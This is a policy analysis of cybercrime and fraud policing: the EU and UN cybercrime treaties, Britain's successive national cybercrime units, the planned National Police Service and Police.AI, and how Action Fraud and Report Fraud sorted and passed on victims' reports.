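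Ireland is the most important exception. It passed its law on 15 July, and several large American providers are likely to put their representatives there, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *The EU's e-Evidence Package Takes Effect Today*. So police in the states that are ready may soon be able to get much of the data they want. In the Center's survey of European police, more than 85% said they sought digital evidence from other countries in some or almost all of their cases.

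An EU order could also require American companies to hand over message content that US law usually bars them from giving to foreign governments. The EU and the United States have been negotiating an agreement to resolve this conflict since the Council approved a mandate in 2019.

### The UN convention

Russia announced a draft of its own treaty in 2016, and in December 2019 it persuaded the UN General Assembly to start negotiations. The assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and states began signing it in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. Like the Budapest treaty, the convention requires states to adopt common offences and cooperate on evidence, but it also covers grooming children and sharing intimate images without consent.

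By early December 2026, 96 countries had signed the UN Cybercrime Convention and three had ratified it, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). It needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Britain, Canada, Australia and two-thirds of EU members have signed, but the United States has not. Soon after the Hanoi ceremony, the crime-policy institute Global Initiative expected that reaching 40 would not take long. With three ratifications in the first year, that forecast looks optimistic, though countries usually ratify well after signing, and Russia plans to put the treaty to its parliament by the end of 2026.

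Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam are the three states that have ratified the treaty, and each has limited its commitment, according to the United Nations' official list of signatures and reservations, *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*. Qatar has opted out of the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, which it considers incompatible with Islamic law and its own legislation. Azerbaijan will treat damage to data as a crime only when the harm is serious. Viet Nam will use the treaty as a basis for extradition only with states that do the same. These exceptions will leave some of the gaps the treaty was meant to close.

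Human rights groups and technology companies object mainly to how widely the treaty applies. States can request electronic evidence for any "serious crime", which the treaty defines as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A government can make insulting its leader punishable by four years in prison and then ask other countries for a critic's messages. Members must also be able to intercept internet traffic in real time for one another. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, see direct consequences for privacy, free expression and fair procedure, and add that governments still disagree over how far independent groups may take part in the meetings that will oversee the treaty.

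Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet, points out that the UN treaty requires countries to help with individual requests but not to store everyone's traffic, and that a state can refuse a request that amounts to political persecution. A state can also refuse if the conduct is not a crime under its own law. This rule, called dual criminality, would have kept de Guzman from being tried in the United States, and it could also protect a dissident's emails from a foreign censor. Few of the UN treaty's critics want to abolish the Budapest treaty, which also requires live interception and allows requests for evidence of any crime. The final UN text is also much narrower than Russia's proposals, which included extremism and "discrediting the authorities". The UN itself defends the treaty as protection for poorer countries. *Sixty-Five Nations Sign First UN Treaty To Fight Cybercrime* (Mishra,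 2025) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres promised at the signing that no country would be left defenceless, whatever its level of development.

These answers are strongest where the country holding the data has independent courts and officials with time to read requests closely. They are weaker where both governments are repressive, since neither will refuse, though such governments could already help each other without a treaty. The harder case is probably a false request, such as one that accuses a journalist of fraud and goes to an official with hundreds of others to process. The right to refuse protects the journalist only if the official recognises the request's real purpose.

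### Whether AI needs its own offence

Governments are already considering additions to the treaty, and a UN meeting in January 2027 will discuss whether to negotiate a protocol. China has proposed making it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI. Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI, extremism, public disorder, offences involving historical content, and a catch-all for other harmful acts committed through computers. Other countries have raised online scams and abuse of women and children.

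The EU, Norway and New Zealand have urged caution, and Britain wants a new offence only if the convention is insufficient and other international agreements leave a real gap. Anjum and Abdalla note that the convention's wording does not depend on the technology used, so it can already cover an offence committed with AI.

Hacking in the Philippines in May 2000 would easily have passed the British tests, since no domestic law covered it and no cybercrime treaty existed yet. Fraud with a cloned voice would fail them in most countries because existing fraud law covers it. A broad offence of spreading falsehoods with AI would make more speech a crime in several countries at once, weakening the protection of dual criminality.

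## Britain's specialist cybercrime units, 2001–2026

British prosecutors would have had a law under which to charge Onel de Guzman, because the Computer Misuse Act 1990 had made hacking a crime. But in 2000 Britain had too few officers who could investigate it. Since then, ministers and police chiefs have created, merged, replaced and expanded specialist units, and in 2026 the government was planning another reorganisation.

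### The National Hi-Tech Crime Unit

In 1996 the National Criminal Intelligence Service commissioned a study, Project Trawler, to identify threats from the growth of information technology. The study recommended national and local computer crime units, as Thomas (2005) reported in *Specialist police units tackle computer crime*.

Three years later the national unit was still only a plan. *Police launch a cyber squad to combat growth of Internet crime* (Bennetto, 1999) described a squad that would draw on universities, the electronics industry and the security services. Police were about to ask the Home Office for funding. David Phillips, the chief constable of Kent, said police were "almost blind" without a specialist team.

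The National Hi-Tech Crime Unit opened in 2001 under Detective Superintendent Len Hynds. The government provided £15 million to the national unit and £10 million to local forces over three years. Willmott, reporting the launch in the trade magazine Personnel Today, listed the unit's tasks as developing intelligence, supporting and coordinating operations, and advising police forces and businesses.

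£10 million over three years, shared equally among 43 local units, comes to about £78,000 a year each, perhaps enough for one or two people and their equipment. In Avon and Somerset, one officer had been recovering digital evidence for the whole force, and the new money paid for a second investigator. Then a national investigation into subscribers to child abuse websites gave the force 220 suspects. They owned more than two computers each on average, and a case took about 15 hours, so the total was 3,300 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for two people.

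The national grant had doubled the force's tiny unit, but a single operation was still enough to overwhelm it. The force estimated that private laboratories would charge millions, so it bought central storage and software that could recognise known illegal images by their digital fingerprints. By 2005 the unit had six people and was also examining computers and phones in murder and robbery cases.

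### What was lost in 2006

In April 2006 the government merged the national unit, the National Criminal Intelligence Service, the National Crime Squad and parts of the customs service into the new Serious Organised Crime Agency. Ministers had a reasonable case for this. According to Future Intelligence, the agency took on the work because organised gangs, its main responsibility, increasingly dominated online financial crime.

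But the Hi-Tech Crime Unit had also served victims who didn't know whether a gang was involved. Companies could report attacks in confidence and speak directly to police specialists. By August 2007, people were asking the government to restore this service, according to the Computer Crime Research Center, a website that collects news on computer crime. A company that found malicious software on its server usually couldn't tell whether a gang, a former employee or a teenager had put it there, so it had no obvious reason to approach an agency for organised crime, and the alternative was the local police station.

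Charlie McMurdie, a Metropolitan Police detective who campaigned for a new national unit, said that if somebody walked into her local station to report an attack on a server, the staff "wouldn't have the foggiest" what the person was talking about.

In a January 2007 report for the authority that oversaw the Metropolitan Police, McMurdie gave the force's assessment that "specialist e-crime units can no longer cope with all e-crime". Police were leaving many incidents uninvestigated even though victims reported relatively few, according to Virus Bulletin's *UK police 'can no longer cope' with e-crime* (2007).

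Her assessment should be discounted somewhat because she was asking for a new unit, which she went on to lead, and police do not manage to deal with all burglary either. But the Home Office, which would have to pay for the unit, conceded much of her argument. In a reply quoted by the legal news service Out-Law, the department said computer crime did not fit easily within local policing and most forces had historically underinvested in dealing with it.

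### The Police Central e-crime Unit

McMurdie's campaign took almost two years to produce any money. Commander Sue Wilkinson, who led on e-crime for the country's police chiefs, asked the Home Office for £4.5 million to set up a unit of about 45 people, some of them from banks and internet providers. The 2007 spending review did not mention e-crime, and McMurdie gave up her post as head of the Metropolitan Police's computer crime unit, reportedly for that reason (Computer Crime Research Center, *McMurdie steps down as head of cyber-crime*). Jacques (2007), in *The Met to go ahead with new e-crime unit*, reported that Wilkinson had left too but that the force would carry on with the plan. The new unit was meant, among other things, to give businesses a central agency to report to again.

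The Home Office backed the Police Central e-crime Unit in the autumn of 2008, two and a half years after the first unit disappeared. The new unit would receive £7 million over three years. McMurdie would lead the project, and the Metropolitan Police would supply most of the staff. Jacques (2008) reported in *Combating e-crime* that there were doubts among businesses about whether the money would be enough.

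They had reason to worry, because the budget was about £2.3 million a year, less than half the £5 million a year that the first national unit had received, and prices had risen since. Its supporters had hoped that technology companies would contribute, and the chair of one industry meeting said that an American equivalent got two-thirds of its funding from industry, according to ITPro's *Infosec 08*. As the unit prepared to start work, it had only about 30 staff. McMurdie also wanted it to raise the technical skills of the country's 140,000 police officers, ITPro reported.

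In 2013 the National Crime Agency replaced the Serious Organised Crime Agency, and its National Cyber Crime Unit took over the work of the older agency's cyber team and the Police Central e-crime Unit. Britain again had one national unit inside a larger agency, as after the merger of 2006. This time the unit had a clear role leading on major attacks, and victims of ordinary cybercrime could report to Action Fraud, the national reporting centre run by the City of London Police.

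The National Cyber Crime Unit also has a team that receives reports of live and serious attacks and decides whether national, regional or local officers should respond. Investigators told HMICFRS in 2019 that they rated the team highly. But more than 60% of the unit's capability depended on the National Cyber Security Programme, a government fund with an end date.

### A unit in every force

The National Crime Agency takes the largest cases, and nine regional organised crime units take others that cross force boundaries. Most of the rest go to local forces. In 2017 a programme led by police chiefs found that only 32% of forces, or about 14 of the 43, had a dedicated cybercrime unit or capability.

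Yet Thomas had written in 2005 of 43 local hi-tech crime units. Those units spent much of their time recovering evidence from computers in all kinds of cases, while the 2017 figure concerned cybercrime itself, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, the £10 million that local forces received from 2001 had not left most of them with a team that could investigate hacking.

In October 2017 the chief constables agreed that every force should have a specialist cybercrime unit. The officers would stay in their own forces, but a coordinator in the regional unit would manage their investigations. The government paid for this through two temporary funds, one for new posts if the force matched the money, and the other for equipment and training.

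To qualify, a force had to meet minimum standards or commit to meeting them. According to the standards, issued in April 2018, "local victims of volume cybercrime often get little or no service". Forces were required to investigate every case referred by Action Fraud and to advise every victim who reported to it on how to avoid another attack. Three-quarters of the people and organisations advised were meant to change their behaviour as a result.

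### The 2019 inspection

The Home Secretary then asked HMICFRS to find out how well the police were responding to cyber-dependent crime. Between April and June 2019, inspectors examined ten police forces, all nine regional units, the National Crime Agency and the national reporting system. They asked all 43 forces for data, read 129 investigation files, reviewed 232 calls from victims and commissioned a survey of 252 more victims. The visits covered fewer than a quarter of forces, so the replies to the national data request are a better guide to how much forces differed.

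The inspectors judged the overall response good. They found that every force had used the new money to increase its capability, so the funding had achieved its first aim within two years. Their report, *Keep the light on*, took its title from a senior officer's hope that enough of the structure would survive after the money ran out to "keep the lights on".

Local forces had between zero and ten staff dedicated to cyber-dependent crime, with an average of two investigators. Twenty forces had a team that handled only these crimes, while 15 gave the work to a wider team, such as one for economic crime.

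The quality of investigations also differed between local and larger units. Inspectors read 103 local cases, about a third of which were investigated by non-specialists, including patrol and neighbourhood officers. Supervisors had not reviewed most of the cases, and no investigator had set out aims. The 26 regional and national investigations were better planned, and supervisors had overseen most of them. Those units take more serious cases, which would get more attention anywhere, but setting out the aims of an investigation takes almost no effort.

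Small teams also had few chances to practise. The national bureau that sorts reports sent out around 2,500 hacking and malware cases a year for investigation. Spread evenly across 43 forces, that is about 58 each, or 29 per investigator in a team of two. Inspectors asked each force they visited for 20 recent calls and ten recent investigations, and some forces could not find that many.

The Crime Survey for England and Wales estimated 976,000 computer misuse offences in 2018. Only about one in 390 reached an investigator through the national system, though victims took some other cases straight to their local force. Larger local teams would have done little to change that, because most offences never reached them. Some of the offences that didn't reach investigators were trivial and many left police no leads, but these figures suggest that forces were short of reports as well as staff.

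Only one of the ten forces inspected had a plan that guaranteed its current staffing beyond 2020. The fund for posts was due to end in 2020 and the fund for equipment in 2021, after which forces would have to pay for both from their ordinary budgets. Specialist staff did not know whether their jobs would continue. Public bodies competed with each other and with private companies for these staff, and pay for the same role could differ by up to £10,000 a year.

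Forces were also neglecting volunteers. Sixteen forces and three regional units used none on cyber-dependent crime, although some special constables, who are volunteer officers with police powers, have day jobs in technology. One force trained its cyber specials and other volunteers alongside permanent staff, and one special wrote software for it. Investigators in one force doubted that mentoring people they considered unsuitable was worthwhile, which is a fair objection if the force has no good way of choosing volunteers. None of the forces or regional units that inspectors visited had an analyst dedicated to cyber-dependent crime.

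The arrangement agreed in 2017 was voluntary. Some forces resisted regional management, and a chief constable could still move cyber staff to other work. Forces also judged for themselves whether they had met the target of investigating every referred case, which the inspectors compared to marking their own homework.

HMICFRS considered this arrangement unacceptable. It recommended that the Home Office, police chiefs and the National Crime Agency revise the structure by November 2020 and consider a national police network for cyber-dependent crime. It suggested counter-terrorism policing, in which regional units work with a national headquarters, as a possible model.

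### The National Police Service and Police.AI

In its January 2026 white paper, the Home Office extended this criticism to the whole of policing. Each of the 43 forces has a chief constable and a police and crime commissioner or equivalent, usually elected, who sets its budget and priorities. National programmes therefore need the agreement of 86 people, any of whom can in effect refuse. Chief constables lead many of these programmes part-time while running their own forces. Forces also buy technology separately, so their systems often cannot share information.

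The government proposed to reduce the number of forces and create a National Police Service for England and Wales. The new service would set mandatory standards, buy equipment and run a single forensic service to replace each force's separate arrangements. Police spend about £550 million a year on forensics, including digital forensics, and employ around 4,000 forensic specialists.

The service would eventually absorb the National Crime Agency and lead on fraud, economic crime and cybercrime. It would also take over the parts of the regional units that deal with cross-border crime, while merged local forces would get the rest. The Home Office expects to move the agency and the counter-terrorism units early in the next Parliament, so the National Cyber Crime Unit will probably stay where it is until at least 2028.

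The white paper also announced Police.AI, a national centre to identify AI tools, test them and help forces adopt the ones that work. At present each force chooses its own tools. The centre will publish a register of the AI that forces use and the steps they took to check its reliability. The Home Office hopes AI tools will speed up investigations and reduce paperwork, which could ease the shortage of investigators' time.

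The £115 million for this work over three years comes to about £38 million a year, or 0.2% of the £18.3 billion that police forces could receive in 2026–27. Central testing could still be good value, since 43 forces would not each have to discover the same product's faults. The length of the funding is more worrying, because the government also funded the units of 2001 and 2008 for three years at a time, and the grants that followed the 2017 agreement lasted about as long. In 2019, HMICFRS found that most of the forces it visited had no firm plan to replace temporary money. If Police.AI pays for testing and forces later have to buy the tools themselves, poorer forces may drop them.

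### The review and the bill

The white paper left the number of police forces to an independent review, due in the summer of 2026. The government chose Lord Hogan-Howe, a former head of the Metropolitan Police, to lead it. Andy Burnham became prime minister before the review was finished. He had overseen Greater Manchester's police as its mayor, and his government wanted to give mayors more power.

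The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told the Home Affairs Committee in September that she had asked Hogan-Howe to test his evidence against the new policy, which would delay his report by a few weeks (*Oral evidence*, 2026). She did not want every police force to match a mayor's area, because in some places that would make forces smaller. Thames Valley would shrink, for example, and two mayors would share Avon and Somerset. Civil servants were drafting a police reform bill to give the National Police Service its legal powers. Mahmood gave no launch date but said she could be firmer about timing once Parliament had the bill.

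By mid-November the Home Office had received the review but had not published it. Shaw (2026) wrote in *Cooke's Recipe for Police Reform* that Hogan-Howe was believed to have recommended having fewer than a dozen forces. Mergers would need legislation, and Shaw saw no prospect of it yet. Two days later Mahmood announced about 200 Local Police Commands, each covering a town or rural area and dealing with crimes such as burglary and vehicle theft. Specialist services would sit above them, with the National Police Service at the top.

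The Home Office's announcement, *Local Police Commands created to tackle everyday crime* (2026), did not say how many forces there would be or what would happen to the boundaries of the four Welsh forces (on the latter, see Mansfield, 2026, *Future of Wales's four police forces unclear under Home Office overhaul*).

Ten months after the white paper, the government had settled the local layer of the new system but had not announced a decision on mergers. Moving the National Crime Agency into the new service, the change that matters most for cybercrime, was still years away.

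### For and against centralising

The argument for a national cybercrime service is stronger than the general argument for larger forces. An attack on a company in Norwich may come from the same people as an attack in Cardiff, so an investigator gains little from working for the Norfolk force. Forces also had an average of two cybercrime investigators each in 2019, too few for anyone to specialise. Merging the forces into 11 would have given each about eight.

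Senior police officers broadly support the whole package, including mergers. Supporters include the heads of the Metropolitan Police and the National Crime Agency and the new chief inspector of constabulary. Sir Andy Cooke, who retired as chief inspector in March 2026, told MPs that the reforms would improve policing and "save a fortune". Mergers would give some of these leaders more power, and the chiefs of a few poorer forces see merging as a way to survive financially, but Cooke no longer has a job at stake.

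Opponents include 29 police and crime commissioners and two deputy mayors, who asked Burnham to stop the mergers. Eleven of the 31 represent Labour, the governing party. They wrote that there was "no evidence, academic or otherwise, that shows that larger forces perform better" and that forces already worked together regionally and nationally. The government plans to abolish the commissioners' posts, so they have an interest too.

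The commissioners are partly right about cooperation. In 2019 the inspectors found that the national system for allocating serious cyber cases worked well, but least well where it depended on local forces, which could withdraw their staff. The commissioners' point about performance is harder to dismiss. In the United States, large police departments were far more likely than small ones to have a cybercrime unit, but that does not show that they solved more cases.

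Cost is another objection. The chief constable of Greater Manchester, who supports mergers, put the initial bill at "a couple of billion quid". Commissioners in north-west England and North Wales warned that reorganisation could take money from frontline policing, as Mansfield (2026) reported in *North Wales police commissioner joins opposition to regional 'mega-forces'*. Mergers would also take up cyber unit managers' time while offenders are adopting AI.

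Another objection to merging forces is the loss of local control. A single force for south-west England could cover both Swindon and Land's End, 240 miles apart. *North Wales Police fear identity loss in UK national police overhaul* (McNicholls Vale, 2026) reported fears in North Wales that a larger organisation would overlook the region's cultural identity and existing partnerships. The Thames Valley PCC's *75% oppose Government plans to merge Thames Valley Police* (2026) reported strong opposition among residents who answered the commissioner's own survey, though people who dislike a plan are more likely to respond. These concerns matter for neighbourhood policing but much less for hacking, whose victims rarely need an officer who knows the area.

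The government could therefore centralise cybercrime policing without merging any forces. HMICFRS suggested roughly this in 2019. If the two reforms are tied together, opposition to mergers could delay a national cyber service, even though few of the objections concern it. The general election that most commentators expect in 2028 could also stop the mergers, since the Conservatives and Reform UK oppose them.

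Centralising also carries risks, as businesses found in 2006 when they lost direct contact with police specialists. The National Police Service would have an even broader remit than the Serious Organised Crime Agency, and its commissioner would have to deal with terrorism, public order and organised crime as well as cybercrime. The white paper would make it responsible for cybercrime but does not settle whether it or the City of London Police would run Report Fraud, which replaced Action Fraud as the public reporting service.

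## Action Fraud and Report Fraud: taking and sorting fraud reports in England and Wales

For more than a decade, police in England and Wales asked fraud victims to report to Action Fraud, by phone or online. A separate office then sorted the reports and sent a minority to police forces. Report Fraud, which has replaced Action Fraud, processes reports in much the same stages.

### Why reporting left the local police

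In 2005 the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser, commissioned a review of how the justice system dealt with fraud. The Fraud Review concluded in 2006 that victims often did not know where to report it. They could go to any of 43 police forces or to various other agencies, which recorded fraud inconsistently and had trouble sharing intelligence.

The Home Office set up a national reporting centre, which was named Action Fraud in 2009. The City of London Police, a small force covering London's financial district, became the national lead for fraud. It established the National Fraud Intelligence Bureau in 2010 to analyse the reports and took over Action Fraud in 2014. Neither Action Fraud nor the Bureau investigated cases. Investigation stayed mostly with local forces, which could still decline cases.

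HMICFRS inspectors examined this system between March and July 2018 at the Home Secretary's request. They visited 11 forces, all nine regional units and the national bodies, spoke to about 750 people, and reviewed around 250 calls and 250 investigations. Their report, *Fraud: Time to Choose*, was published in April 2019. They found many faults but thought that returning to local reporting would recreate the problems of 2006, and nobody they consulted could suggest a realistic alternative to a central service.

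### How a report moved through the system

If the man in Leeds who paid £8,000 for a van that did not exist had tried to report it in early 2018, he could have filled in an online form at any time or phoned on weekdays between 8am and 8pm. Callers waited 16 minutes on average, twice as long as two years earlier, and 37% hung up before anyone answered. People abandoned 44% of the online reports they started. Some of these callers and online users probably tried again later, so the figures overstate the number of victims who gave up.

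The call handler could take down the details but had no access to the bureau's database, Know Fraud, and so could not tell him later what had become of his report. Software in Know Fraud looked for links between reports and scored each one on "solvability factors" such as bank account details, names, addresses and email accounts. Reports that scored above a threshold went to one of 24 human reviewers, who looked for leads that police could act on. Victims whose reports went no further received a letter saying that police would take no action for the time being, though their details stayed in the database and might match a later report.

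About 7,000 reports a month went to the reviewers, or 291 each. Working 20 seven-hour days a month, a reviewer had a little under half an hour per report. Some could be assessed in 20 minutes, but others needed enquiries that took more than two months. By the time of the inspection, the queue was up to three months long.

The bureau responded by reviewing fewer reports. Staff could not change the threshold in the software, so they shortened the queue by setting a higher one of their own and taking no action on reports that fell between the two.

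When a reviewer found a viable lead, the bureau disseminated the case, meaning it sent it to a police force to consider investigating. It chose the force based on where the leads pointed. If the van seller had used a bank account belonging to someone in Cardiff, the Leeds man's case might have gone to South Wales. But the account was in Dublin and the seller in Montreal, so a reviewer might well have found nothing a British force could readily pursue.

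Forces could ask the bureau to send a case elsewhere, but they sometimes waited up to four weeks for a reply. One force had a team of eight checking whether cases belonged to it, which took up to two months.

The one exception was that forces had to respond directly if they had arrested a suspect, the fraud was happening or had just happened, or there was a local suspect. Some forces stretched these rules to cover vulnerable victims and cases in which evidence might disappear. The inspectors disliked this because a victim who happened to ring the local police had a better chance of an investigation than one who followed the official advice. This was unfair, but the forces had good reason to worry about evidence, since call handlers could not secure any and a three-month queue gave an offender time to empty an account.

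### Whom the score left out

Sorting by solvability is a reasonable way to use scarce investigators, who may spend weeks finding nobody if they have only a deleted messaging account to work from rather than a name and a bank account number. But the score, as the inspectors described it, measured the chance of solving a case and ignored the harm done. A victim who had paid £300 into a traceable account could rank above one who had lost £30,000 to someone harder to trace.

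The Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026) describes a man in Essex who sent £20,000 in gift cards to somebody he believed he was in a relationship with. Frauds like this tend to leave few of the details that earned a high score. Essex Police and a Victim Support case worker did help the man, but only after he aroused suspicion by trying to buy gift cards and later to open a bank account for the supposed partner.

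The score also depended on how well victims filled in the form. In 2018 they could skip important sections online, and nobody checked the quality of online reports, so a case could go uninvestigated because the victim had left a box blank. Reports about offenders who hid their tracks well also scored low, which probably steered police towards careless offenders.

In a separate check for people at risk, the bureau's reviewers searched new reports for words such as "suicide" and could quickly send a victim's details to the local force for support. The bureau also sent each force a monthly list of everyone in its area who had reported a fraud, but staff in one force used the list only to count the names.

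In 2017–18 around 150,000 of roughly 270,000 reports never reached a reviewer. Of the 120,000 or so that did, about 80,000 went no further. Many of the dropped cases were surely hopeless, and some of the rest would have cost more to investigate than the victim had lost, but nobody had looked at most of the reports closely enough to know which.

### What forces did with their cases

Forces could close the cases they received without investigating them. In four of the 11 forces, supervisors allocated at least 90% of the bureau's cases for investigation. Another force allocated only 10%, and in one month it closed 96% without investigating. A member of staff explained the approach: "If there is an excuse not to investigate it, we will use it." Inspectors read some of the closed cases and found that most had good evidence and some had an identified suspect.

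In 2017, two forces together received 46% of the cases the bureau sent out, and closed 37% of those without investigation. They therefore dropped about one in six of the cases nationwide that a reviewer had judged worth pursuing.

One officer told the inspectors that "fraud does not bang, bleed, or shout". Only two of the 11 forces had made it an explicit priority, and four had fewer than ten dedicated fraud investigators. Some teams could handle only one investigation at a time, so other cases went to officers with no fraud training, whose supervisors often had none either. Agencies passed large frauds back and forth because none of them had to take the cases. The City of London Police led on fraud nationally but could not give orders to other forces.

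Many forces did not know how much fraud they had. Five of the 11 could not tell inspectors how many fraud reports they had allocated for investigation. One listed the number of frauds as zero in its own assessment of local crime. In all 11, the number of cases the force had recorded differed from the number the bureau had sent.

Victims saw little of this. Some received a letter from a police force saying it would not investigate their case, and then a letter from the bureau saying that the force had the case.

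Eleven forces are a quarter of the total, and the inspectors warned that their case samples were too small to judge performance on their own. Two of the 11 were also unusual, the City of London Police because of its national role and the Metropolitan Police because of the number of cases it received. But the differences between forces were so large that a bigger sample would probably not remove them. Two people with the same evidence could get opposite results depending on where the suspect's bank account was.

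### The 2021 revisit

The inspectors made 16 recommendations, including a national policing strategy for fraud, published performance figures for Action Fraud, clearer case files from the bureau, and proper explanations to victims when a force decided not to investigate. In early 2021 they again inspected 11 forces, only three of which had been in the first inspection. *A review of 'Fraud: Time to choose'* reported that ten recommendations had been implemented, two partly and three not at all, while one no longer applied. The inspectors concluded overall that "not enough has changed".

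Some of the changes were useful. Police chiefs had adopted a national strategy, the bureau's files were easier to read, and forces received weekly lists of victims and used them better. The proportion of forces that properly told the bureau what happened to their cases also rose, from 40% in 2018–19 to 87% in 2020–21.

Other recommendations had been carried out formally, but not fully in practice. The City of London Police had sent every force guidance on what to tell victims, but only two of the 11 forces gave their call handlers all five pieces of information that the inspectors wanted victims to have. Of the 43 forces, 24 had published their policy on investigating fraud, but inspectors found 14 of those policies hard to locate, even though they knew what they were looking for. Action Fraud's waiting times had not improved.

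The remaining problem was staffing. Fraud made up more than a third of the crime in the official victim survey, but only 1,618 full-time equivalent police officers and staff, less than 1% of the workforce, investigated it. HMICFRS's *Victims of fraud still receiving a poor service from police*, the press release for the revisit, called the gap between the work and the resources the fundamental problem. On the 2017–18 figures, the bureau's cases alone would have come to about 25 a year for each investigator, even after it had filtered out 85% of reports. That caseload would have been hard to manage because some fraud investigations take years.

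### A funnel for one year

The inspectors' data for 2017–18 follow reports from one end of the system to the other. The figures for reports and later stages come from a chart and are rounded.

| Stage | Number | Per 1,000 frauds in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds against individuals, estimated by the Crime Survey (year to June 2018) | 3.3 million | 1,000 |
| Reports reaching the bureau | 270,000 | 82 |
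| Reports read by a reviewer | 120,000 | 36 |
| Reports sent to a force | 40,000 | 12 |
| Reports with a charge, summons, caution or similar outcome | 10,000 | 3 |

The largest loss of cases came before police had done anything, because most victims did not report the fraud. When the Office for National Statistics asked why, the main reason they gave was that they had not heard of Action Fraud. Doubling the number of charges per report would have raised the last figure from three in 1,000 to six in 1,000.

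The last column is only a rough guide, because the stages do not cover the same group of crimes. The survey covers only frauds against individuals, while Action Fraud also took reports from companies. The survey year also ended three months later than the reporting year. Some cases that ended in a charge had probably gone straight to a local force because the suspect was local, so they never depended on a score or a reviewer.

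A bigger difficulty is that a charge in 2017–18 usually concerned a fraud reported in an earlier year, when there were fewer reports. The outcome figures were also incomplete because many forces were not yet sending theirs regularly. One offender may account for hundreds of reports, so 10,000 reports with an outcome could mean far fewer than 10,000 offenders.

The number of reports depends on whether one includes those that banks and the fraud-prevention body Cifas send to the bureau. With those included, the total for 2017–18 was over 600,000. That figure would make the reporting gap look less than half as wide, but many of the reports came from companies protecting their own accounts, and the customer may never have contacted the police.

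The survey estimated 4.15 million frauds against individuals in the year to September 2025. Action Fraud received 67,000 reports of the most harmful types, such as romance and investment fraud, which made up 21% of its total. That implies about 320,000 reports in all, or 77 for every 1,000 frauds, slightly fewer than in 2017–18. Courts sentenced 3,631 people for fraud in the same year, roughly one for every 1,140 estimated frauds. These figures do not show how many cases police forces received or investigated.

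These numbers don't mean that police should have solved 4 million crimes. A quarter of the frauds involved no financial loss, and the Home Office says more than two-thirds of cases have an international element. Officers repeatedly told inspectors in 2018 that investigation alone could not solve the problem of fraud, and the inspectors agreed. A report can also be useful without leading to a charge. A bank may freeze an account because of it, or police may learn from it that offenders have changed their methods, as they did when 956 reports mentioned AI in 2025–26.

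### Fewer prosecutions

Fraud prosecutions have fallen by 56% since 2015, according to the Home Office's strategy. The fall happened before court, as police and prosecutors brought fewer cases. About 82% of prosecutions over the past five years ended in a conviction, so the courts are not the main reason, at least for the cases that reach them.

Fraud cases now take more than 626 days to reach a charge, compared with 80 days for the average case. The Home Office blames the growing volume of digital evidence and outdated law, including the disclosure rules, which require investigators to share material that might help the defence. In 2018 some investigators told inspectors that they had little training in disclosure and were learning on the job. Forces had also stopped assigning specialist disclosure officers to complex cases because they were short of staff.

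The national reporting system does not fully explain the fall. Between 2015–16 and 2017–18, reports rose from 220,000 to 270,000, while the number of cases the bureau sent to forces fell from about 50,000 to 40,000. But the number of reports with a criminal justice outcome hardly changed. Forces had also cut their fraud teams to save money or to deal with other crimes, so better sorting of reports would have been little help where teams could not take on the cases.

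### Nearly ten years to replace the system

When the City of London Police took over Action Fraud in 2014, it knew the technology was inadequate. It planned a new system for April 2016, but the first part did not arrive until October 2018. This part let victims track their reports online and sent reports to the bureau immediately instead of several times a week. Work on the analysis side went badly, and by 2021 the force had a strained relationship with its suppliers and had concluded that the system was not fit for purpose, was not worth fixing and would have to be started again.

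Ministers agreed the scope of the second attempt in October 2020, after officials had compared six options, including a merger with the police's non-emergency phone line and website. The Home Office's *Next Generation Fraud and Cyber Crime Reporting and Analysis Service* (2022) put the cost at £212.4 million over eight years and gave May 2024 as the expected opening date. It also warned that the schedule was tight, because the existing contract was due to end in February 2024.

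In June 2023 City of London Police announced that it had chosen Capita and a second supplier for the Action Fraud replacement (*New suppliers appointed for Action Fraud service replacement*, 2023). The second was the consultancy PwC. By February 2024 officials were telling MPs that the service would not be ready that April, according to The Record's *UK police admit Action Fraud replacement will not be live by April* (2024). The next target date was April or May 2025. The Record asked the force and both companies what had caused the delay, and none of them explained it.

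Report Fraud opened on 4 December 2025, when City of London Police began redirecting people to it from Action Fraud. This was 19 months after the date in the 2022 plan and more than nine and a half years after the date for the first replacement. The national advertising campaign followed in January 2026. The second phase of the new system's analysis platform had already gone live in March 2025, according to a City of London Police performance report.

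The cost of the service is unclear. *New £150m service will stop, block and catch more fraudsters* (Jacques, 2024) gives a lower figure than the Home Office's earlier £212.4 million, but the two may not cover the same costs or years. The Home Office figure includes running the service and works out at about £27 million a year, or £83 per report at 2025 reporting levels. The City of London Corporation, the local authority for the financial district, says it has contributed £13.2 million and will add £2.5 million a year (City of London Police).

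£83 is small compared with the average loss of £10,300 that victims reported in the year to October 2025. Whether the money is well spent depends on what the reports lead to. The 2022 assessment predicted £401.5 million in benefits from fewer people falling victim again and more offenders being caught or disrupted.

### What the first results measure

Report Fraud is meant to fix many of the faults that inspectors found. Victims can get advice by webchat before they report, and the phone system puts them in a queue according to their needs. The service can alert a bank in time to stop a payment, and local police receive more information with each case. Report Fraud will also work with the Online Crime Centre, a new body in which police and companies share data. But the City of London Police still sends forces only the cases it considers viable, so a victim whose offender left no trail may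 get a faster answer but no investigation.

The force published its first results in 2026. The average time to review a report, decide whether to send it to a force and update the victim had fallen from 37 days to five. More than 180,000 victims had received an "outcome" between January and June (City of London Police, 2026). Over 10,600 had received specialist support, and customer satisfaction averaged 93%.

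The fall to five days is a real improvement if it lasts, but it is not entirely clear what the figure measures. Parallel Parliament's *Report Fraud* (2026), a copy of a minister's written answer to Parliament in February, gives almost the same numbers. The minister said that the average time to send *viable* reports to a local force was 5.25 days between November 2025 and January 2026, down from 37.25 in the same months a year earlier. If the later figures use the same measure, they cover only the minority of reports that go to forces and give little indication of how long everyone else waits. The minister's period also included a month of Action Fraud, so the new analysis platform may have contributed more to the improvement than the new public service.

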